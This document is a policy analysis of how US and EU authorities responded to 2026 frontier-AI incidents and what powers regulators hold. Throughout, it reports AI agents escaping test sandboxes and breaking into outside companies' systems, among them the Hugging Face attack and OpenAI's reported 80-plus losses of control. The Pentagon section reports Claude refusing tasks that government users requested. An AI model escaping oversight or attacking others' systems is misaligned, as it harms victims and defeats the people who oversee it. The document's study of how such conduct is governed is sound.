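- Any use of the model might count as an export. This reading fits the order best, but has the weakest support in the regulations.

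Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the problem with the last reading. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. In 2016 the department said that merely having potential access to technology was not a release. Its regulations also exclude object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

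The department's earlier advice supports this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls did not cover it.

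The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. If a rival can reproduce many of a model's abilities from its answers, access to the model is closer to a technology transfer than access to an online spreadsheet is. The Harvard essay rejected this argument because the regulations also don't treat the possibility of laboriously extracting source code from object code as a release. That comparison is fair, but it would be less persuasive if distillation proved much easier than reconstructing source code.

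Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might help the military intelligence services of listed countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave that fear a factual basis, but said that using it to justify a worldwide licence requirement was unprecedented. The requirement also barred British engineers, which a danger from Chinese military intelligence does not obviously justify.

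### Why courts have little say

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a company can usually ask a court to overturn a federal agency's decision on the grounds that it was arbitrary or that the agency did not follow the required steps. Congress exempted most decisions under the export-control statute from this review. The exemption makes some sense, since these decisions often rely on secret intelligence, and a delay of a few weeks can defeat the purpose of a control.

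A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its statutory powers. Claims of the second kind rarely succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared one to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. A judge who thought that Lutnick had overreacted to a trivial jailbreak therefore could not have overturned the order for that reason alone. The judge would have had to find that export law clearly did not cover the order.

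Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. Legion, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, argued among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the restrictions a week later, so the court probably had little left to decide. The department therefore remains free to make the same claim about online access again.

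### How access came back

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick let selected "trusted partners", including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. Anthropic's foreign staff could also use it again. Lutnick explained that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained restricted, presumably because far more people could use it.

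On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Lutnick said the company had agreed to detect and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for these and future releases, and report any malicious activity to the government.

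Lutnick thus got one company to promise to report misuse, which no federal law required at the time. Neither the promise's deadlines nor any penalty for breaking it became public. He also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Less than a month earlier, Trump had signed the testing order, which expressly avoided creating a licence for new models.

The episode alarmed people who disagreed on other issues. On 18 June, members of the House questioned the department about the action, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) described as a significant new use of export controls. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip controls under Biden, thought the administration was right to take dangerous models seriously. But in an interview for Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026), he objected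 that other developers now had to wonder whether they would get the same letter whenever someone found a flaw. He was also struck that Canadians could not use the models while, in his view, loopholes still let the chips used to make such models reach China.

Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It said this order met none of those conditions.

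### The Pentagon's objection

In February, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had the opposite complaint, that Anthropic restricted its models too much. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic's terms banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

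In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and demanded that he accept similar terms by the 27th. Amodei refused on the 26th. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later his chief information officer ordered it removed from the department's systems within 180 days. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the later court opinion.

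On 27 February, Trump had already used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Public accounts describe his part and Hegseth's, but they do not describe a White House adviser taking part in the formal decision. The case is still relevant to advisers because it shows what an agency can do to a company the president has publicly condemned.

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated his company as a security risk and the other treated its product as essential to national security. The act lets the government have its orders filled first, but it is much less clear whether officials can use it to force a company to accept terms it has rejected or to retrain a model to remove its limits. Hegseth chose the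 designation instead, so no court had to decide whether the act gives officials that power.

The threat to use the act remains. In the interview of 19 June, Trump said he would use it to control the AI industry, but was "not sure" he needed to. By then he thought Anthropic had behaved responsibly. Asked whether the company was a security threat, he answered, "Well, not now. But a week ago, maybe." The Pentagon still kept its designation of the company.

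### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth relied on two government procurement statutes. Congress wrote both to protect government systems from dangerous equipment, such as hardware in which a foreign spy service has hidden a listening device.

The older of the two powers, now section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, applies only to defence purchases. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. The other power, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across the government and refers to "any person" who might sabotage a product, secretly add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use.

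Under the 2018 act, the head of an agency must decide in writing that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency head must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, but can postpone both in urgent cases. Hegseth postponed them, and Anthropic received an email the day after his decision.

Challenges under the 2018 act can go only to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue there over the designation under that act. It challenged the other designation and the administration's broader restrictions in a trial court in San Francisco.

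Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August and granted a permanent injunction. She held that a company that openly enforced its contract in good faith was not an adversary under section 3252. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements about AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). She wrote that officials had acted out of "a desire to make a public example" of the company.

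The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. The majority reasoned that commanders could not be sure Claude would work when they needed it. On this reading, a supplier "manipulates" a product by limiting what it does, even if its motives are good.

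The majority also rejected the First Amendment claim. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the act for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

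The majority was right that a weapon which might refuse to work is a military problem, but a buyer with that worry can usually choose another supplier without declaring the first one a security risk. The label had a wider effect than the loss of a contract, because companies that work for the Pentagon must also remove Claude from that work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer pointed out that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals the court cited, and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The court relied instead on the company's control over training and future updates. Nearly every frontier developer has that control, so the ruling could apply to any of them that disagrees with the Pentagon about acceptable use.

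On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) was more optimistic about Anthropic's chances in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counting three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. As of 4 December, the court did not appear to have decided on the request.

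Until it does, the designation under the 2018 act remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised defence contractors to keep treating it as binding despite the California ruling. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He said the department did not use Claude for "war activities", according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), published by the partisan blog Freedom Bunker. The same article, citing CNBC, reported that the military had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the contract talks collapsed.

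Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, an estimate no court has confirmed. The company still raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report, called this the most any company had raised in such an offering. The sum was about 400 times the value of the Pentagon contract.

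### Were the limited releases voluntary?

In the third case, OpenAI limited a release without a published order. On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it would release its new GPT-5.6 models first to a "small group of trusted partners", and said it was doing so at the government's request. It had shown the government what the models could do and told officials which partners would take part. It described the limit as a short-term step toward wider availability "in the coming weeks", but said it did not want this kind of government process to become the long-term default.

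In July the government reportedly went further and began deciding which organisations could have early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, under a programme called Gold Eagle. CNBC attributed this to two people familiar with the matter, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The companies had previously chosen the members of their own early-access schemes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The White House said that participation was voluntary.

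Good evidence supports the White House's account. No agency is known to have ordered OpenAI to do anything. A US official told The Information in June that the administration was unlikely to impose restrictions like those Anthropic faced on other companies. The companies also had their own reasons to release powerful models gradually. Anthropic restricted access to the first Mythos model in April, and there is no sign that the government made it do so.

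The timing makes the companies' account easier to believe. Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Amodei had refused a request from White House officials and received a binding order within hours. OpenAI's executives would have noticed this without anyone threatening them. McGuire thought the events of June had shown that the supposedly voluntary testing regime was mandatory in practice. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported growing concern among developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene.

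A court would probably want more evidence of coercion than this, because punishing one company may not count as threatening another. "Voluntary" was therefore probably legally accurate, but it poorly described how free OpenAI was to refuse in late June.

The argument was also about who should choose the customers for early access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". A bank with early access can repair its software before its competitors, so an official who decides who gets access can favour some companies as well as reduce risks. If CNBC's sources were right, officials exercised more control in July than Trump's June order provided for, because under the order developers help to choose the trusted partners.

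The cost of these limits is unknown. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of lost sales, and it might have released GPT-5.6 in stages anyway. No company is known to have challenged the requests in court. A company that did would have had trouble identifying a government decision for the court to overturn.

### Which powers suit a safety problem?

The table compares the government's main options. The speeds are those of 2026.

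| Option | Original purpose | Speed | Use for a safety problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | None set by statute | Hours or days, if the company agrees | Can target the exact problem; fails if the company refuses |
| Is-informed letter | Keep sensitive exports from dangerous users abroad | About a day after Jassy's reported warning | Can stop access quickly, but only for foreign nationals |
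| Supply-chain-risk designation | Keep unsafe products out of government systems | Five days from refusal to decision; up to 180 more for removal | Protects government systems, not the public |
| Defense Production Act order | Secure supplies for national defence | Threatened, not used | Better suited to obtaining a model than to withholding one |

An informal request is the fastest and most precise option. Officials can ask a company to repair one safeguard, or to wait two weeks while banks update their software, without finding a statute that covers the request. This works best when the company agrees that there is a danger. When a company has disagreed, the government's next step has so far been much harsher and less precise.

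The is-informed letter shows that export controls are poorly suited to preventing Americans from misusing a model. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks said, an American criminal could have used it just as well as a foreign one, but Lutnick's order did not apply to Americans. It protected the public from both only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. A company that checked its users' passports could have kept the same unsafe model online for every American. Export controls are much better suited to preventing a foreign government from obtaining a model's weights.

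The supply-chain designation is a reasonable tool if the government fears that a supplier has hidden something harmful in a model. It does little for public safety, because the company can still sell the same model to everyone else. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon used it against limits that the company regarded as safety measures. A developer that watched both disputes would have learned that the government could punish it for safeguards that were too strong or too weak.

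The Defense Production Act gives the White House more power to obtain things from companies than to stop them from acting. Biden used it to demand reports, and the same power would help an adviser learn about a model's dangers. The act provides much weaker support for an order to delay a release.

These powers do little or nothing about two of the summer's safety problems. An export order does not stop a company's American staff from running a dangerous model on the company's own computers, and a procurement ban affects only government work. If OpenAI had refused to pause its tests after the Hugging Face attack, the White House could have made business harder for the company, but none of the powers the White House used in 2026 would have let it order the tests to stop.

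## How does this compare with a regulator created by statute?

A company that refuses a White House adviser's request breaks no law, but one that refuses a regulator's demand for documents can end up in court or pay a fine. Several authorities with that kind of power began investigating frontier developers in 2026. The table compares a White House adviser with three of them: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the European Union's AI Office and California's authorities. The last column covers the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car safety regulator Congress set up in 1970.

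| Power | White House adviser | FTC | EU AI Office | California | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | No, can only ask | Yes: civil investigative demands and section 6(b) orders | Yes: article 91 of the AI Act | Incident reports under SB 53; attorney general's subpoenas under older law | Yes: reports, records and subpoenas |
| Inspect | No | No routine right to enter offices | Model and source code (article 92), but not offices | No | Yes: factories, vehicles and records |
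| Test | Only what a company volunteers | Products on sale | Yes: article 92 | No | Yes: vehicles and parts |
| Order a halt | No | After a hearing, or through a court | Can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model (article 93) | Only through a court | Can order a recall after finding a defect |
| Penalise | No | About $53,000 per violation, but usually not for a first deceptive practice | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (article 101) | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53; $2,500 under unfair-competition law | About $28,000 per violation, up to about $139 million for a related series |
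| Publish | Yes, within secrecy laws | Yes, without trade secrets | Limited by confidentiality rules | Yearly anonymised summaries from 2027; companies publish their own safety plans | Recalls, complaints and investigation files |
| Review by a court | Hard to obtain for an informal request | Courts enforce demands and review final orders | EU courts can cancel decisions and change fines | A court decides on any penalty | Courts enforce and review recall orders |
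| Outlast an administration | Depends on the post; the AI czar's has no statute | Yes, but the president can dismiss its members | Yes | Yes, unless Congress overrides state law | Yes, but the president chooses its head |

### The Federal Trade Commission

When FTC staff suspect that a company has broken section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, the agency can send the company a civil investigative demand. This is a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony. The company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the FTC refuses and the company still does not answer, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce it. The company risks punishment for contempt only if it then disobeys the court's order.

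Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC require reports from companies it does not suspect of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, as O'Brien (2024) reported in *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wanted to know whether the big companies' investments in the smaller ones gave them undue influence. FTC staff published their findings a year later. No other federal power comes as close to the general monitoring that White House advisers attempt. The FTC could use Section 6(b) to ask every developer how often its agents had escaped their sandboxes.

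In October 2026 the FTC chose the narrower tool and sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic about possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents and safeguards, along with some of the companies' marketing material, citing an anonymous source quoted by Axios. The marketing matters because a deception case depends on the difference between what a company told people and what it did.

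The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It can order the company to stop and then seek up to about $53,000 for each violation of the order. So an FTC case over the summer's incidents would probably end with rules for a developer's future conduct rather than a large fine.

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. It supervises companies, including American ones, that provide general-purpose AI models in Europe. Under article 55 of the AI Act, providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

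The office's enforcement powers over these companies took effect on 2 August 2026. It can start with a request for information under article 91. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself under article 92 and demand access to it, including its source code. Under article 93, it can require safety measures or, in serious cases, the model's withdrawal from the European market.

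Under article 101 the Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules, for ignoring a request or for refusing access to a model. Three percent of turnover exceeds €15 million for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so the percentage is what matters to a large developer. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

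The office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Some concerned safety, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

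It is also uncertain how far the act covers a model still in testing. Some lawyers think it applies only once a model is on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market. A company that disagrees could ask the EU's courts to decide.

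### California and other states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, these larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the plan must cover topics such as internal governance and the security of unreleased weights.

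Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The larger developers must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, a penalty the attorney general has to seek in court.

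SB 53, California's AI safety law, did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law treats a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, wrote a broader bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener called SB 53's narrower coverage a mistake.

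OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attacks on other companies' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In November the state published its own recommendations for new legislation, including ongoing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

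New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require independent safety audits from 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the New York, Illinois and California laws as sharing a framework of published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The differences still matter to a company that discovers an incident, because New York's reporting deadline falls 12 days before California's normal one.

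### One unexplained incident

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, is testing a model when its agents break into a parts supplier in Ohio and a software firm in France. Nobody is injured. Alder confirms the break-ins in a short statement but declines to say how the agents got out or how long its staff had known.

A White House adviser can ask Alder for documents but cannot require it to provide any. Alder may still cooperate to stay on good terms with the government.

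The FTC would need a reason to suspect an unfair or deceptive practice. Suppose Alder's website assured business customers that it tested its models in sealed environments. The FTC could send a civil investigative demand for the test records and question the engineers. If Alder refused, a court would probably enforce the demand. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about reports the FTC had required from companies, the Supreme Court held that such a demand is valid if the agency has authority to make it, the demand is clear enough and the information is reasonably relevant. The FTC would probably get the records, but it might take many months.

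The AI Office could ask the same questions under article 91, and if Alder didn't answer, it could fine the company without first going to court. Alder's best defence would be that the model was only a test version, but the break-in at the French firm would help the Commission answer that. If both victims were in Ohio, the Commission would have a much weaker claim that the incident affected the European market.

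In California, Alder would probably have no duty to report the break-ins under SB 53, for the same reason OpenAI had none. The attorney general would have to rely on older laws, as Rob Bonta has done with OpenAI. Around the end of September, he served the company with an investigative subpoena in an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and other cyber incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) also encouraged anyone with information to come forward.

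Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office said the company had not answered its "detailed questions" about the incidents (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The complaint describes OpenAI's response to the subpoenas as little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

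OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would keep doing so. He also pointed to its published technical reports and said the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer had found (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

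The state did learn one important fact from OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Covino and colleagues had suggested that Congress ask every developer for almost the same count. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* pointed out that the figure is the company's own and covers losses of control, not confirmed attacks.

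Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a claim more often associated with pollution. He wants a court to change how the company works, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 for each of the two named defendants. The court might count them differently, but an order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter far more. The lawsuit also gives the state access to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence and a judge can punish a refusal.

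NHTSA has no authority over Alder, but it has dealt with a similar problem. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. NHTSA already required companies to report such crashes, but Cruise's first reports left out the dragging. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and give the agency more information about its operations. Cruise later paid another $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report.

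NHTSA did not have to prove that the car was unsafe to penalise Cruise, because the incomplete report was itself a violation. Bonta has a harder task because no law clearly required OpenAI to give California a full account of the Hugging Face attack. He has to show that the company's conduct or public statements broke much more general laws.

### Is the executive route faster?

Speed is the most obvious reason to leave monitoring to the White House. Kratsios had been briefed on the Hugging Face attack by 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its role. The FTC sent its demands about 12 weeks after the announcement, the AI Office asked its specific questions after 15 weeks, and California sued after almost 17. The government's quickest action of the year was Lutnick's order taking Anthropic's two newest models offline, issued within about a day of the warning.

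Legislatures are even slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the AI Office got its enforcement powers over general-purpose models more than five years later. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU had to rush to revise the act when generative AI arrived. During the same period, US presidents issued one major executive order on AI safety, revoked it and issued a new testing order.

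But a company has no duty to make a briefing complete, as it could have when answering a regulator. Kratsios's early information was probably wrong in places, and he had no power to demand a correction. Lutnick's order was fast because Congress had already given his department export powers with few procedural limits, so it is evidence that a statute can allow quick action as well as evidence for executive discretion. A legislature could let a safety regulator issue short emergency orders, followed by a hearing, and one of the bills before Congress would do that.

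### Secrecy, expertise and flexibility

Supporters of the executive route also point out that some information is dangerous to share. A report explaining how a model broke into a bank might help someone repeat the attack. The White House can bring in the National Security Agency, which has classified knowledge of foreign attacks that neither the FTC nor a state attorney general normally has.

Companies worry about disclosure too. In December 2025 xAI sued to block another California law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

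However, that lawsuit was about publication, and a regulator can require a report without publishing it. The FTC has to protect trade secrets it obtains, and California keeps incident reports out of its public-records system. A statute could also require a regulator to work with the National Security Agency. The need for secrecy is a much better reason to restrict who reads a report on a dangerous model than to let the company decide whether to write one.

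The case for executive expertise is stronger. By May 2026, the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported. The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, but it has strong technical staff whose work companies find useful.

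The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office because its power to evaluate models was not yet in force in May. There is still no public sign that it has used that power. A regulator with the right to examine a model may also lack staff who understand it, and California too was short of technical staff. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that, after the legislature passed SB 53, Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

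SB 53 also shows the value of flexibility. Its definition of loss of control is limited to cases of death or injury, so it excluded the most important incident of the law's first year. A White House adviser can ask about any incident the day it happens. Legislators can reduce this problem with broader wording. Congress wrote the FTC's basic powers decades before anyone had a computer, and the agency can still use them to investigate AI agents. But broader wording gives companies less warning of what the law forbids, and the same lack of warning worried other developers after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

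### Duties, reasons and appeals

The main argument for a statute is that companies have to comply even when they would rather not. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits.

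Europe's experience gives this argument some support. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office. They had also told the Commission about their hacking incidents in July before announcing them, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. There is no comparable public account of early notice to the White House. The Commission's enforcement powers were then days from taking effect, and a company that expects a regulator to have the power to fine it has good reason to start on friendly terms. But the companies may have notified the Commission simply because European organisations could have been at risk.

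Statutory duties are also more stable. Biden's reporting duty ended on the day Trump returned to office, whereas a president who dislikes the FTC Act must persuade Congress to change it. Whether a regulator uses its powers still depends on who runs it. In July 2023, under Khan, the FTC began investigating whether ChatGPT had harmed consumers, but it had not announced a case by the time she left. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can also dismiss FTC members who pursue a company he wants to protect. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic while working with them on the Accord through the Super Intelligence Force.

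State authorities are less exposed to pressure from the White House. Trump cannot dismiss Bonta, whom Californians elected. But he can challenge state laws in court, as his December 2025 order told officials to do, or ask Congress to override them.

Regulators usually have to give reasons as well. The AI Office must explain the purpose of each request, and a company can appeal against a fine to judges, who may cancel or reduce it. Anthropic had neither a full explanation nor a full right of appeal when Lutnick restricted its models. These safeguards also protect the public. If a regulator has to write down why a model is dangerous, outside experts can point out evidence it has misunderstood or a worse danger it has missed.

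### Have the statutory bodies done much?

As of 4 December 2026, none of the three authorities was known to have fined a frontier developer for the summer's incidents. Bonta's case could take years, the FTC has not said when it will finish, and the AI Office is still reading the answers it received. A critic could reasonably say that White House officials acted faster, since they got six companies to agree to hire auditors in the time regulators took to send letters.

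Older regulators have failed in more serious ways. General Motors sold cars with a faulty ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. NHTSA's staff considered opening an investigation in 2007 and 2010, but decided against it both times. GM did not begin its recall until 2014, and a compensation fund later linked the defect to 124 deaths. Throughout this period, NHTSA had the power to demand records, inspect factories and order a recall. But its staff did not understand how the switch affected the airbags, and GM had not told the agency what its own engineers knew.

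That failure is a warning for AI regulators, who will also depend on companies for technical information, but it does not show that the agency should have had less power. GM had broken a legal duty to report the defect promptly, so the government could supervise it more closely and fine it $35 million, then the maximum, which Congress later raised. With only a voluntary promise to rely on, officials would have been even less likely to find the defect and would have had no clear basis for a penalty afterwards.

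A mandatory test can be weak for similar reasons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal to make developers submit models to the Commerce Department's testing centre before release. Under the proposal, the centre could not block a model, and a company could release it if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would have force only if the centre had enough staff and equipment to keep up with every new model. It added that because there were only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

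### What Congress is considering

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which they had published in June. The bill's duties depend on a developer's size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

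| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; undergo a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
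| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development, over three years | Let a licensed outside organisation assess its safety work at any time |

The assessors would need a licence from a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. An assessor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. The company could demand a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Fines could reach $10 million a day for breaking an order and $1 million a day for breaking most of the other rules.

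The power to suspend internal use would go beyond any power the White House used in 2026. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That could prevent another letter like Lutnick's if the official cited such a risk as the reason. Alder would probably have to report its two break-ins, because the bill lists loss of control as a reportable incident, apparently without requiring an injury.

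Supporters include the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, which drew attention to the emergency power as a unique part of the bill. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that the bill gives the new under secretary a long list of duties, many due within 180 days, but establishes the office in a single line among the definitions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

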